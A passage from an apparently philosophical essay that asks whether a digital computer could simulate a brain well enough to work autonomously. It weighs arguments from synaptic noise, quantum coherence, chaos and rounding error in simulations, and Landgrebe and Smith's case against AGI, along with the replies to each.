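Noise limits what the brain can do with fine detail, but it may also help. Bartol and colleagues suggest that unreliable synapses could save energy, since only the long-term record has to be stable, not the response to every spike. They also compare synapses with two computing techniques. In one, a program explores possible answers by picking them at random, with more probable answers picked more often. In the other, called dropout, a neural network trains with randomly chosen units switched off, so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any particular combination of them.

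Both techniques run on digital computers, using random numbers that a program calculates. A simulated synapse can work the same way. If the real synapse releases transmitter for one spike in five, the program takes a random number between 0 and 1 for each spike, either calculated or from a physical source, and releases transmitter when the number is below 0.2. Matching the pattern of the noise is harder. If neighboring synapses tend to fail together, independent draws will reproduce each synapse's failure rate but not the behavior of the group. The modeler then has to measure how the failures are correlated, which is laborious, but the difficulty doesn't come from the signals being continuous.

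### Counting conscious states

Knight (2025), in *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer*, estimates how much information consciousness requires and argues that the brain, considered as a digital computer, couldn't hold it. A sip of red wine feels different if your last sip was white, even though your senses receive the same input at that moment. Knight infers that a conscious state depends on everything a person has experienced before, and that specifying it therefore requires the whole history.

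Knight estimates that the smallest distinguishable moment of experience takes about 200,000 bits, mostly for touch and vision. At 15 such moments a second for 100 years, a person has 47.3 billion of them, which take 9.46 × 10¹⁵ bits in total. To estimate the brain's capacity, he multiplies 86 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each and by the 4.7 bits of Bartol and colleagues, which gives 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bits. By these figures, a lifetime of experience requires 3.4 times the brain's capacity. He concludes that the brain doesn't produce all of consciousness, that it uses some non-classical form of computing, or that current estimates of its capacity are badly wrong.

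The inference about history is mistaken. A bank balance depends on every deposit and withdrawal, but the bank can record it in a few digits because many different histories lead to the same balance. To reach his conclusion, Knight would have to show that every difference in a person's past, however small, makes a distinguishable difference to her experience now, but the wine example shows only that some recent differences do.

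The numbers are also too uncertain to support a 3.4-fold gap. Knight compresses the raw data of a video frame about 2,000-fold, to 25,000 bits, because much of it is redundant or invisible to people. He does not compress touch, which he puts at 150,000 bits. If touch could be compressed tenfold, the whole moment would take about 40,000 bits and a lifetime about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ bits, less than his figure for the brain's capacity.

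Even if Knight were right about the brain, a digital computer could have more memory than a brain. His 9.46 × 10¹⁵ bits would fit on about fifty 24-terabyte hard disks. His argument is about whether the brain is a classical digital computer, so it gives no reason to think a digital computer couldn't run a business.

### Quantum coherence

One of Knight's alternatives is that the brain uses quantum physics in a way that ordinary computers don't. The best-known theory of this kind comes from Roger Penrose and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff. They propose that proteins in microtubules, which are tiny tubes inside cells, enter a shared superposition, a combination of different states at once. The superposition then ends through a process connected with gravity. Penrose thinks that no program can calculate the outcome of that process. If he is right, and if the outcome affects when neurons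 fire, the brain does something that no digital computer can simulate.

When a superposition interacts with its surroundings, its parts stop acting together, which physicists call decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that in the brain's warm, wet tissue this would take about 10⁻¹³ seconds for microtubules and as little as 10⁻²⁰ seconds for neurons that are about to fire. The neural activity involved in thinking takes between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, so even the longer of Tegmark's times is too short by a factor of at least ten billion.

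Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modeled a different superposition from the one in their theory. Using their own assumptions, they calculated that theirs would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, and they suggested that ordered water around the microtubules might extend this to 10⁻² seconds or more. Tegmark's figures therefore don't settle the matter, but the reply depends on special protection that nobody has shown to exist in living neurons.

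Even long-lasting superpositions would not establish the second premise, because ordinary quantum physics is computable. Penrose also needs his claim that superpositions end according to a rule no program can calculate. No experiment has confirmed such a rule, and a proponent would also have to show that people need it to manage their affairs.

### Digital signals in the auditory nerve

Hundreds of thousands of people already have a digital device that sends signals to part of their nervous system. The device, a cochlear implant, helps people whose inner ear no longer turns sound into nerve signals. A microphone picks up the sound, and a converter turns it into numbers. A small computer splits these into frequency bands, often 12 to 22 of them, and measures the loudness of each. It then sends electrical pulses to a row of electrodes in the inner ear, typically hundreds of times a second per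 electrode, with stronger pulses for louder bands. The pulses make the auditory nerve fire, and over weeks or months the brain learns to hear them as speech.

The implant discards most of the fine detail in the sound wave, but many users can understand sentences in a quiet room without reading lips, and some can talk on the telephone. They usually find music and noisy restaurants much harder. A major reason is that current from each electrode spreads through the fluid of the inner ear and stimulates many of the same nerve fibers as neighboring electrodes do, so adding electrodes helps less than expected.

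Some early cochlear implants sent continuous waveforms to the electrodes. In 1991 Blake Wilson and colleagues compared this method with sampling the signal and delivering it as brief pulses to one electrode after another. They tested seven patients who already had implants, and all seven understood speech better with the pulses. Continuous currents that flow at the same time interfere with one another inside the ear, and delivering the pulses one at a time avoids this.

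A bookkeeper with a cochlear implant can follow a phone call about a late invoice and decide what to do next. Her brain still makes the decision, because the implant replaces the work of sensory cells in the ear, not the cortex.

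## Does chaos put the brain beyond digital simulation?

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz tried to repeat part of a weather simulation by typing in rounded numbers from a printout. The new run soon diverged from the old one and produced entirely different weather. The cause was chaos, behavior in which tiny differences between two starting states grow exponentially.

Highfield tells this story in a September 2026 post to answer people who say that if consciousness comes from analog computation, such as Miller's interacting brain waves, a digital computer can simulate it. He replies that brains are full of feedback and chaos, while a digital computer can represent only a finite set of numbers. He writes that, given enough time, a digital simulation of a chaotic system "can become a different creature altogether", and that using more digits won't fix this.

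This argument for the second premise is about consciousness. To apply it to working autonomy, a proponent would have to add that people can run their own affairs only because of features of brain activity that rounding destroys. Highfield's evidence comes from his co-author Peter Coveney, who directs the Centre for Computational Science at University College London. Coveney and two colleagues studied a system far simpler than a brain.

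### The doubling map

Take a number between 0 and 1 and double it. If the result is 1 or more, subtract 1. Then repeat. Mathematicians call this rule the doubling map and write it as x → 2x mod 1. It is the procedure that would read the digits of a neural network's weight one by one. Here it is applied to 0.8125, which is 0.1101 in binary:

| Step | Decimal | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.8125 | 0.1101 |
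| 1 | 0.625 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

In binary, doubling a number moves every digit one place to the left, and subtracting 1 removes the digit that crosses the point. A number with four digits after the point therefore reaches zero in at most four steps, and one with a million digits reaches it in at most a million.

Most real numbers have binary digits that never end, so the rule never takes them to zero. One third, which is 0.010101… in binary, alternates forever between 1/3 and 2/3. The digits of an irrational number never settle into a repeating pattern, and for almost all irrational numbers they look like fair coin tosses. The value then moves over the whole range, spending equal time in parts of equal size, and its long-run average is 1/2. The rule is also chaotic. Two starting values that differ by 0.001 are about half the range apart after nine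 steps.

A computer that runs the doubling map with standard 64-bit numbers gets a long-run average of 0. Li (2004), in *When Chaos Meets Computers*, proved that the value reaches zero after about 53 steps on average and never takes more than 1,074. The computer can double a binary number exactly, so the error comes from storing the starting value, which replaces all of its later digits with zeros. Li cautions that the result doesn't carry over directly to most chaotic systems.

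### Errors that last however many digits there are

Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019), in *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, studied multipliers other than 2. Scientists who simulate turbulence or molecules know they can't follow one exact path for long, but they hope that averages over a long run will still be right. Boghosian and colleagues tested this on a system whose true averages they could calculate.

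There are about a billion 32-bit numbers between 0 and 1. Each leads to exactly one next number, so every run eventually repeats a value and then loops. For each multiplier, the researchers found all the loops and the share of starting values that ends in each. From this they calculated the results a computer would give after infinitely many runs of infinite length. They then compared the averages of x, x², x³ and so on up to x¹⁰⁰ with the true averages.

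For even multipliers, every run ends at zero. For odd multipliers, the averages were nearly right, but their errors were about a hundred times larger than rounding alone would cause. Fractional multipliers gave plausible but wrong results, with errors of up to 7.5 percent for 3/2 and 14 percent for 4/3. The true system has infinitely many loops, but with a multiplier of 3/2 the computer's version had ten, the longest of them 11,050 steps long. With 4/3, which gave the worst errors, no loop was longer than 3,567 steps.

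Boghosian told Tufts Now (2019) that this is a problem "on all current and future digital computers." In the Science Museum's *The problem with digital computers*, Coveney concluded that "Computers can't simulate everything". They have good reason to think extra digits won't remove the problem. A standard computer number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, however many digits it has, so the computer can never store 1/3 exactly or reproduce the loop between 1/3 and 2/3. A base-three machine could store 1/3 but would have the same trouble with multiples of three.

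This has been proved for the doubling map and inferred from the 32-bit results for multipliers such as 4/3, in both cases for runs that never end. Using more digits postpones the problem. Corless (2025), in *Numerical Methods for Chaotic ODE*, reports that for simple rules like these the longest loop grows roughly as the square root of how many numbers the machine can represent. Ten more binary digits give about a thousand times as many numbers and make the longest loop about thirty times longer.

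### How the reachable numbers run out

Errors can appear long before a run starts to loop. Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026), in *On the Statistical Reliability of Chaotic Simulations at Reduced Precision*, studied how quickly this happens, because AI chips are increasingly designed for short numbers and scientists are under pressure to use them. They tested the doubling map, two similar rules that multiply by 4/3 and by the golden ratio (about 1.618), and the logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x). They ran each rule with numbers of every length from 1 to 24 significant binary digits (24 is the length in the standard 32-bit format). For each length, they traced every number between 0 and 1 that the machine can store, a total of 1,065,353,217 numbers at 24 digits.

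Each stored number leads to exactly one next number. If two numbers round to the same next value, the two runs are identical from then on, whereas in a truly chaotic system they would have separated. Some numbers have no number leading to them, so a run that starts at one can never return to it. After one step those numbers are out of use, after two steps so are the numbers that could be reached only from them, and this continues until only the numbers in repeating loops remain.

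For the logistic map with ordinary rounding to the nearest number, the results were:

| Significant binary digits | Numbers still reachable after 100 steps | Steps until averages are off by 0.01 | Smallest error in a run from evenly spread starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | under 1 million | 381 | 0.0005, at step 95 |
| 11 | 125 | 12 | 0.005, at step 14 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.03, at step 4 |

The errors measure how far, on average, the computed values would have to move to match the correct distribution. For the third column, Ah-Weng and Coveney started with values that already had the correct distribution and tracked their drift away from it. For the last column, they started with evenly spread values, as a scientist who didn't know the correct distribution would. The averages first became more accurate as the influence of the starting values faded, then less accurate as fewer numbers remained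 reachable. With 24 digits, the error in an endless run is 0.097, about two hundred times the error at step 95.

An extra digit usually reduces the error, but it can increase it. The long-run error of the logistic map is 0.016 with 23 digits and six times as large with 24, because the extra digit happens to produce worse loops. The loops can also make a result depend on where the run began, even though the starting point eventually stops mattering in the true system.

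Ah-Weng and Coveney also tried rounding at random, the remedy that keeps small changes to a neural network's weights from being lost. With 24 digits, this made the error for the golden-ratio rule 165 times smaller after 10,000 steps, but with 11 digits it made the error 2.4 times larger. Random rounding has no effect when a result needs no rounding, so a run gets stuck if it reaches a number such as zero, from which every calculation is exact. A run that moves at random among only a few numbers soon reaches one like this. The doubling map never needs rounding, and it reached zero within 149 steps under both rounding rules and at every digit length tested.

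They recommend collecting averages from many shorter runs instead of a few long ones. A scientist who has time for a million steps might do ten thousand runs of a hundred steps each, all from new starting values. That is good advice for estimating an average, but it won't help with simulating a bookkeeper. Her decisions depend on her earlier ones, so the simulation has to keep its errors small throughout one long run.

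Ah-Weng and Coveney acknowledge that short numbers have worked well in weather and climate models, and suggest that this may be because such models track so many quantities. A model with only twenty quantities of 32 binary digits each has 2⁶⁴⁰ possible states. If the length of its longest loops grew as the square root of that number, they would be around 2³²⁰ steps long, which is more than any computer will ever run. But nobody has shown that this square-root rule holds for large models, and Ah-Weng and Coveney warn that a run could still get trapped.

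### How many digits a finite run needs

A bookkeeper's career is finite, so a proponent can't rely on what happens to a simulation in infinite time. For any finite run, one can calculate how many digits are enough to follow the exact path of a chaotic system. Rounding the starting value to *b* binary digits causes an error of about 2⁻ᵇ, which then grows exponentially. If the error must stay below a given tolerance until the end, the number of digits needed is

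b = log₂(1/tolerance) + (growth rate × time)/ln 2.

In *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?*, Angelidis, Makris and colleagues (2025) give the same relation the other way around, as how long a calculation of a given precision can be trusted.

In the doubling map, errors double at each step (a growth rate of ln 2), so each step uses up one binary digit of precision. Following the map for 50 steps with an error of at most one part in a thousand takes about 60 binary digits, 50 for the doublings and about 10 for the tolerance. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has only 53 significant binary digits, but programmers can use longer numbers. Although the error grows exponentially, the number of digits needed grows only linearly with the number of steps.

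Researchers have tested this on three equations for rising and sinking air that Lorenz published in 1963. *Influence of round-off errors on the reliability of numerical simulations* (2017) reports that following one solution up to time 10,000 took arithmetic with 4,180 decimal digits, and that a second calculation with 4,515 digits confirmed the result. Corless gives the growth rate for these equations as about 0.905, so the formula predicts some 3,930 digits plus a few for the tolerance, close to the 4,180 used.

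Nobody knows the corresponding rate for a whole brain. Suppose that small differences in its activity doubled every five thousandths of a second. Simulating an eight-hour working day would then take about 5.8 million binary digits, or roughly 0.7 megabytes, for each quantity in the model. That is an enormous amount of precision, but it is finite, so chaos alone doesn't make the calculation impossible in principle. However, nobody could measure a nerve cell's voltage to millions of digits, because thermal motion scrambles all but the first few, and new random disturbances arrive every moment. A simulation that had to follow the exact path of one particular brain would therefore fail, whether the machine was digital or analog.

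### Putting the lost digits back

A simulation that only has to match a system's statistics needs far fewer digits. The doubling map goes wrong on a computer because each shift leaves an empty place at the right-hand end, which the computer fills with a zero. Suppose the computer tosses a coin instead and writes a 1 for heads and a 0 for tails. Starting from 0.1101, the first step gives either 0.1010 or 0.1011. After four steps, coin tosses have replaced all the original digits, and from then on each of the sixteen possible values is equally likely.

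With four digits, the average value is 15/32, or about 0.47, and the true average is 0.5. With fifty digits, the difference is less than a quadrillionth. This repair is legitimate because almost every real number has later digits that look like coin tosses. Rounding removed those digits, and the coin tosses replace them with others of the same kind. The program's statistics will be right, although it won't follow the path of any starting value chosen in advance.

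A proponent might correctly object that a digital computer calculates its "random" digits, so they must repeat eventually. But a widely used generator called the Mersenne Twister repeats only after 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1 numbers. If that isn't enough, an engineer can attach a physical source of random digits to make a hybrid machine.

A computer can even run the doubling map without randomness if it stores fractions as pairs of whole numbers. Starting from 1/11, repeated doubling gives the numerators 1, 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3 and 6, which then repeat, so the value visits every eleventh between 0 and 1 equally often. The average is exactly 1/2. The average square is 0.318 instead of the correct 0.333, but a suitable denominator near a million makes that error smaller than a millionth. The false zero therefore comes from one way of writing numbers, although Boghosian and colleagues are right that any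 finite machine must eventually repeat itself. Angelidis and colleagues also used exact fractions to compute a close relative of the doubling map without error, and from it they calculated the logistic map to any precision they wanted. Few systems are this convenient, because under most rules the fractions get longer at every step.

Noise can also help with more realistic equations. *Climate Modelling in Low-Precision* (2021) describes runs of Lorenz's three equations with numbers of different lengths. With standard 16-bit numbers, the solution soon fell into a false loop. With random rounding, 16-bit numbers gave statistics close to those of 64-bit numbers. Random rounding also improved results in a coarser 16-bit format, but they were still noticeably wrong, so noise can't make up for every loss of precision.

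### Shadowing

A computed path of a chaotic system soon leaves the true path that begins at the same point. But a true path from a slightly different starting point may stay close to the computed one throughout. Mathematicians say that this true path shadows the computed one, and they have proved that such a path exists for certain well-behaved chaotic systems. The doubling map with coin tosses is an example. The starting digits, followed by all the tosses in order, are the digits of a real number. The exact path from that number under the doubling map never differs from the computed path by more than one unit in the last stored digit.

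When shadowing holds, a computed run resembles something the real system could do, but not necessarily what it usually does. If the computer fills the empty places with zeros, the run that starts at 0.1101 is an exact true path, so it shadows itself perfectly. But it ends at zero, which almost no other starting value leads to. Corless found the same problem with the Gauss map, which takes the fractional part of 1/x. He proved that every computed path has a true path that stays beside it forever and starts within four times the rounding error. Yet every computed path ends in a loop, which almost no true path does. Boghosian and colleagues are therefore right not to be reassured by shadowing. Also, no one can usually tell whether a given realistic model is well-behaved enough for shadowing to hold.

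Corless prefers a different defense of simulation. He ran Lorenz's equations up to time 50 twice, with slightly different accuracy settings. The first variable ended at 2.04 in one run and −3.41 in the other, but plots of the two solutions looked the same. He then checked the first run's curve against the equations and found that it exactly solved Lorenz's equations with a small extra push, never larger than about 0.00016. The push changed the path completely but hardly affected how much time the solution spent in each region.

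Corless argues that a useful model's statistics must stay nearly the same under small disturbances, because every model leaves something out, such as the trucks that pass the laboratory. This applies at least as well to brains. As Novak observed, people stay intelligent through daily changes in body temperature and nutrient levels, which disturb nerve cells far more than rounding in the sixteenth decimal place would.

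The comparison is imperfect because a computer's rounding errors aren't random. They depend on the values being rounded, and errors that are always in the same direction can have a larger effect than noise of the same size. This happened with the doubling map, where the missing digits were always zeros. Corless acknowledges that numerical errors can be correlated with the solution, and suggests that anyone worried about this check for such correlations. He also says nobody has fully explained why long simulations usually get their statistics right.

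### Whether autonomy needs one exact path

If you run a digital simulation twice from the same numbers, it makes the same rounding errors and follows the same path. *Computer modelling and natural phenomena* contrasts this with a real double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another. No matter how carefully you return it to its starting position, it takes a different path within a few seconds, because the position is never exactly the same twice.

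A brain is like the pendulum in this respect. Suppose someone could restore the bookkeeper's brain to its state at nine on Monday morning, as exactly as physics allows. Her synapses would release transmitter at slightly different moments the second time. If her brain is chaotic, these differences would grow, and by ten she might be phoning a different late payer, but she would still close the accounts. If autonomy required following one exact path, she would have been autonomous the first time but not the second.

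A proponent could reply that on both Mondays her brain did something a brain can do, while a simulation might drift into activity that no brain would ever produce. This much better objection changes what the second premise has to claim. A simulation would now fail only if it got the odds wrong, by doing things in some situation that she would hardly ever do, or by never doing what she usually does. The results of Boghosian and colleagues are relevant to that claim because they concern statistics, but they would support it only if the errors were large enough to spoil the work and neither numbers with more digits nor added noise could reduce them.

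Her work also gives her chances to correct her mistakes. If she misreads an invoice, a total fails to match and she looks for the error. Two versions of her who read the invoice differently at ten o'clock may therefore have identical ledgers by noon. Her thoughts may be chaotic from one second to the next, but checks like this make the month's results much less sensitive to small differences in her thinking. A simulation that noticed mismatched totals as reliably as she does would benefit from the same checks.

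### The comparison with weather

Klatzmann and Doerig use weather models to answer the argument from chaos. Weather is chaotic, so a small numerical difference soon leads to a different forecast. But a chaotic system stays close to an attractor, a limited set of states that it keeps moving through, and a simulation can leave the true path without leaving the attractor. A climate model can't predict whether it will rain in Boston on a given day in thirty years, but it can roughly estimate how often it will rain there in July. Computer simulations also reproduce the size and speed of hurricanes, how they form, and their calm eye.

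Klatzmann and Doerig then ask why chaos would be crucial for consciousness when it isn't crucial for the formation of hurricanes. A proponent could make the claim testable by predicting that a person is conscious when her brain is at one place on its attractor and unconscious at another. The matching prediction for autonomy would be that the bookkeeper can manage her work only while her brain is on a particular path. Nobody seems to have proposed such an experiment.

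The comparison shows that a chaotic system can still be simulated usefully, but not that a simulated brain would work, since meteorologists start from well-tested equations for moving air and can check their forecasts against the weather every day. Boghosian and colleagues, by contrast, expect complicated systems to have worse errors than their simple map. The record of weather models so far counts against that expectation, but some evidence supports it. Angelidis and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which Qin and Liao found that numerical errors could greatly change the statistics of a chaotic system spread out in space, as well as its path.

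Statistical agreement could fail in several ways that matter for a bookkeeper, including on rare events. For example, the average of x¹⁰⁰ depends almost entirely on values of x above about 0.95, so a simulation can get the average of x nearly right but the average of x¹⁰⁰ badly wrong. Similarly, a simulated bookkeeper might handle ordinary invoices as well as the real bookkeeper but pay forged ones ten times as often. Tests on typical months would probably miss the difference.

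Rounding could also stop a simulated brain from learning. Ah-Weng and Coveney note that when a simulation's time steps are very small, rounding can erase the change at each step, so the simulated quantity stops changing. If this happened to the strengths of simulated synapses, the program would work well at first but never learn a new customer's habits. Steps that are too large cause a different error. Corless simulated a simple model of a star's motion in a galaxy and got chaos that wasn't really there when he made the steps slightly too long. He could detect the error because the energy, which should have stayed constant, began to vary.

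A brain has no single quantity like energy that must stay constant, so its modelers would have to rely on Corless's more general advice to rerun the simulation with different precision and step sizes and check whether the results that matter change. This test would catch many numerical errors, but not a mistake in the equations. Averages can also mislead if a person's life is non-ergodic, meaning its average over time differs from the average over many possible lives. A simulation could then match the average behavior of a thousand bookkeepers without matching how any one of them would manage over thirty years.

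## Could anyone obtain the model of a brain that a simulation needs?

To simulate a brain, a programmer needs equations for its activity, values for the constants in those equations, and a starting state. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that nobody will ever have all of these. The book came out in 2022, with a second edition in 2025, and its authors defended it in an October 2026 paper, *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They accept that the brain is a physical system, and that a computer could follow its behavior if someone supplied the right model. Slightly shortened, their argument runs:

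1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to a human being's.
2. The only way to engineer that is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Such an emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts the system's behavior.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. Therefore AGI is impossible.

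These steps are about intelligence, but they apply fairly easily to working autonomy too. Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AGI also covers a machine that handles the problems of the human world about as adequately as people do, and such a machine could presumably keep a company's books without help. Step 2 serves as the third premise because it rules out every other method.

The argument doesn't depend on continuity. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, points out that Landgrebe and Smith deny that intelligence is computation, whether analog or digital. An engineer building an analog computer also has to know which equations it should implement, so a hybrid machine wouldn't help. This makes the argument harder to escape than one about rounding errors, but even if it succeeds, it applies to analog computers as much as to digital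 ones.

### What Landgrebe and Smith mean by a complex system

A complex system, in their sense, has seven features, which Simon summarizes:

| Feature | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Evolving character | Parts, and whole kinds of part, come and go |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of part affect one another in different ways |
| Force overlay | Several of the basic forces of physics act at once |
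| Non-ergodicity | Averages over possible states don't tell you what one system will do over time |
| Drivenness | Energy from outside keeps the system from settling down |
| Context-dependence | The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting |
| Chaos | Small differences grow into large ones |

They say that nobody can obtain a "synoptic and adequate" model of such a system. A synoptic model is one that an engineer could use to build or emulate the system. It is adequate if its errors don't matter for the purpose at hand. In an earlier review of the book, Simon (2023) illustrated the claim by pointing out that you don't know whether it will rain next Saturday and can't reliably beat the stock market.

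The definition of "adequate" requires simulation only to within a tolerance, so whether a model is adequate depends on how much error its purpose allows. Landgrebe and Smith think it allows very little, and write that for an AGI doing complex tasks in natural surroundings, "inexact predictions are insufficient". But the bookkeeper's own predictions are inexact. She doesn't know which customers will go bankrupt this year, so she sets aside a reserve for bad debts.

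### A gamble that most players lose

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith put most of the weight on non-ergodicity. They illustrate it with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth grows by half or shrinks by 40 percent. In other words, the coin multiplies it by 1.5 or by 0.6. Someone who starts with $100 faces four equally likely results after two rounds:

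| Tosses | Wealth |
|---|---|
| Win, win | $225 |
| Win, lose | $90 |
| Lose, win | $90 |
| Lose, lose | $36 |

The average is $110.25, a gain of 5 percent per round, yet three players in four have lost money. Over a long game, a typical player wins about half the rounds, so each pair of rounds multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, which is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round. After a hundred rounds, the average wealth is about $13,150, while the typical player has 52 cents. Only about one player in seven is ahead, and a few extremely lucky ones hold nearly all the money.

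This is a good warning against judging a single life by an average over many, but the gamble is easy to simulate. A program that tosses a virtual coin and multiplies gets the average, the typical result and the share of winners right. The logarithm of wealth rises by 0.405 after a win and falls by 0.511 after a loss, so its average change is −0.053 per round, whether you follow one player for a long time or many players for one round. The game is therefore non-ergodic in dollars but behaves regularly when we measure the logarithm of wealth.

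Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example does not generalize to real complex systems, which lack its recurrent patterns, so their argument must rest on something other than non-ergodicity. In the gamble, we know the factors and the odds, and they never change. It would be much harder to model if the casino changed the factors without telling anyone or switched to a different game, because we would then have no stable rule to put into the program.

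A process can also be ergodic yet very hard to model. A well-made random number generator produces all its values equally often, so its averages are easy to estimate, but someone who sees only the output may never work out the rule that produces it.

They also say that the molecules in a bottle of water move ergodically when the bottle is at rest, but non-ergodically when someone heats or shakes it. Engineers can still predict well enough how long a kettle takes to boil. Landgrebe and Smith even count all of inanimate nature among the complex systems whose behavior mathematical models can't capture. They are right if "capture" means predicting every molecule, but engineers don't need to do that to build kettles and bridges. If it means predicting well enough for some purpose, much of engineering is a counterexample.

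### Training data and the future

Non-ergodicity is supposed to matter most for machine learning. A programmer who trains a network to sort invoices might test it on 1,000 past invoices and find that it gets 20 wrong, an error rate of 2 percent. According to statistical theory, this rate is a good guide to future errors if the future invoices come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of invoice is as common as before and calls for the same treatment.

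Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition always fails where human beings are involved. A program might learn from five years of records that a hotel chain pays within thirty days. If a pandemic then closes the hotels, the program's low error on past invoices doesn't guarantee low error on new ones.

Landgrebe and Smith are right about the guarantee, but a program can do well without one. The bookkeeper has no guarantee either, since everything she knows about customers also comes from the past. Her knowledge still helps when a hotel closes, because its invoices still have to add up and she has seen other customers run out of money. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", which they call intelligence. But people have to learn bookkeeping before they can do it. If twenty years of experience help the bookkeeper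 in a situation she has never met, the past contains information about new situations, and Landgrebe and Smith need a further reason why a person can use it and a machine can't.

### What the universal approximation theorem leaves out

Defenders of neural networks often cite the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved in 1989. Under this theorem, a network with enough units in a single layer between input and output can match any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as you like.

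Squaring a number between 0 and 1 is a simple example. Each unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, then rises in a straight line. Sixteen units with evenly spaced thresholds can approximate the curve of *x*² with sixteen straight segments, to within 0.001. With thirty-two units, the largest error is a quarter as big.

Landgrebe and Smith name three limits on what the theorem shows about intelligence. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training on a finite set of examples will find them. It applies only to a bounded region, while people keep encountering situations outside the old bounds. It also assumes that there is a fixed function to approximate, and Landgrebe and Smith doubt that human behavior follows one.

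The squaring network shows why the bounded region matters. It learned to approximate squaring only between 0 and 1, so if you give it the number 2, it extends its last straight line and outputs 2.94 instead of 4.

The doubt about a fixed function is weaker. The bookkeeper treats the hotel differently after it closes, so no fixed rule can predict her decision from the hotel's name alone. But a rule could take in everything she has read and heard so far, including the news about the hotel, and give the odds of each thing she might do next. That rule wouldn't need to change when the world does. It would be enormous, and nobody knows how to write it down, so the question is again whether training could find it. Landgrebe and Smith agree that networks have enough capacity to represent what is needed.

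*Toward a formal theory for computing machines* makes a similar reply to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. It says that a Turing machine can simulate every physical system "whose defining equations are known", but that nobody knows the equations of a brain. A full physical description would have to cover roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings that constantly exchange energy and information with them.

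They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment, because it would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system. But a person also lives only one path. A simulated bookkeeper would have to respond when the hotels closed, but her employer wouldn't ask her to predict it.

### Rapaport on two kinds of "cannot"

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, William Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, distinguishes two meanings of "cannot be modeled": nobody now knows a method (an "epistemic cannot"), or no method could exist (a "logical cannot"). He argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert the logical cannot but give evidence only for the epistemic one. They compare their result to the ban on perpetual motion and name the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility, but they offer no proof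 of that kind. They repeatedly refer to "existing" mathematics or "known" types of model.

Landgrebe and Smith rely largely on the judgment of physicists when they argue that future mathematics won't be able to model complex systems. They say a method for doing so would have to be a bigger advance than the calculus, and it would mean that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg were wrong to think such an advance impossible. Rapaport observes that this is an appeal to authority, and that people before Newton and Leibniz couldn't have foreseen the calculus either. He also quotes a complex systems textbook that Landgrebe and Smith treat as authoritative, whose authors reject the view that such systems can never be understood.

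Another of the book's examples of mathematical impossibility is the *n*-body problem, the problem of predicting how several objects move under one another's gravity. There is no general solution in ordinary formulas for three or more bodies. But Simon notes that NASA steered a spacecraft into an asteroid 160 meters wide and 7 million miles away. Its engineers calculated the path step by step, as the program for the cooling tea does, and got a good enough answer without an exact formula.

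Rapaport's more important objection is that AGI may not need a complete model of the brain. Human intelligence covers a range, and a machine only has to fall within it. A self-driving car doesn't need a mathematical proof of safety to be safer than human drivers. He also quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." He thinks a partial model may even work better, since an agent that tried to account for everything would have too much detail to handle.

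Rapaport is a little unfair to Landgrebe and Smith when he takes "adequate" to mean "perfect", because their definition allows errors that don't matter. But he is right that they apply a very strict standard in practice. At one point they write that any approximation of a complex system must fail because its results will "deviate exponentially from reality". This repeats the argument from chaos, which only applies to a simulation that has to follow one exact path.

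By 2026 their wording had moved closer to Rapaport's epistemic "cannot". They now say that a brain may be possible to simulate in principle while the models remain impossible to obtain in practice, and that they do not think the human mind can create the necessary mathematics. They still call AGI mathematically impossible, but an opinion about what mathematicians will manage to invent doesn't establish that, however well informed it is.

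### Coping with the world and copying a brain

Simon reconstructs the case as two arguments about whether the brain is a computer, by which he means whether computations in our brains explain human-level intelligence.

The coping argument starts from the premises that some complex systems have no adequate model, yet people cope in a world full of them. If the brain were a computer, it could cope only by modeling these systems adequately. The argument's conclusion is that the brain is not a computer.

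Simon grants the claim about models for the sake of argument but questions the word "cope". If coping means doing as well as someone with accurate models of the weather, the markets and other people, then human beings don't cope. They pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella, lose money on shares and accidentally offend their friends. If coping only means getting by as people do, a computer might do it too, with rules of thumb and rough statistics. For example, to set a reserve for bad debts, the bookkeeper needs only an estimate of how much customers will fail to pay, and a program can calculate one from past losses.

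According to the emulation argument, the brain is a complex system with no adequate model, so nobody can emulate it well enough, and therefore it isn't a computer. Simon answers by distinguishing one particular brain from a brain of the right kind, and like Klatzmann and Doerig, he points to simulated hurricanes. A simulated brain might make different choices from yours and still be as intelligent as a person.

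He also compares the question to the drum machines of the 1980s. The SP-1200 placed its beats on a rigid grid, so it couldn't reproduce a human drummer's tiny variations in timing. The result sounded different, but it was still music. Likewise, to show that computers can't be intelligent, someone would have to show that the ways their processing differs from human thought make them unintelligent.

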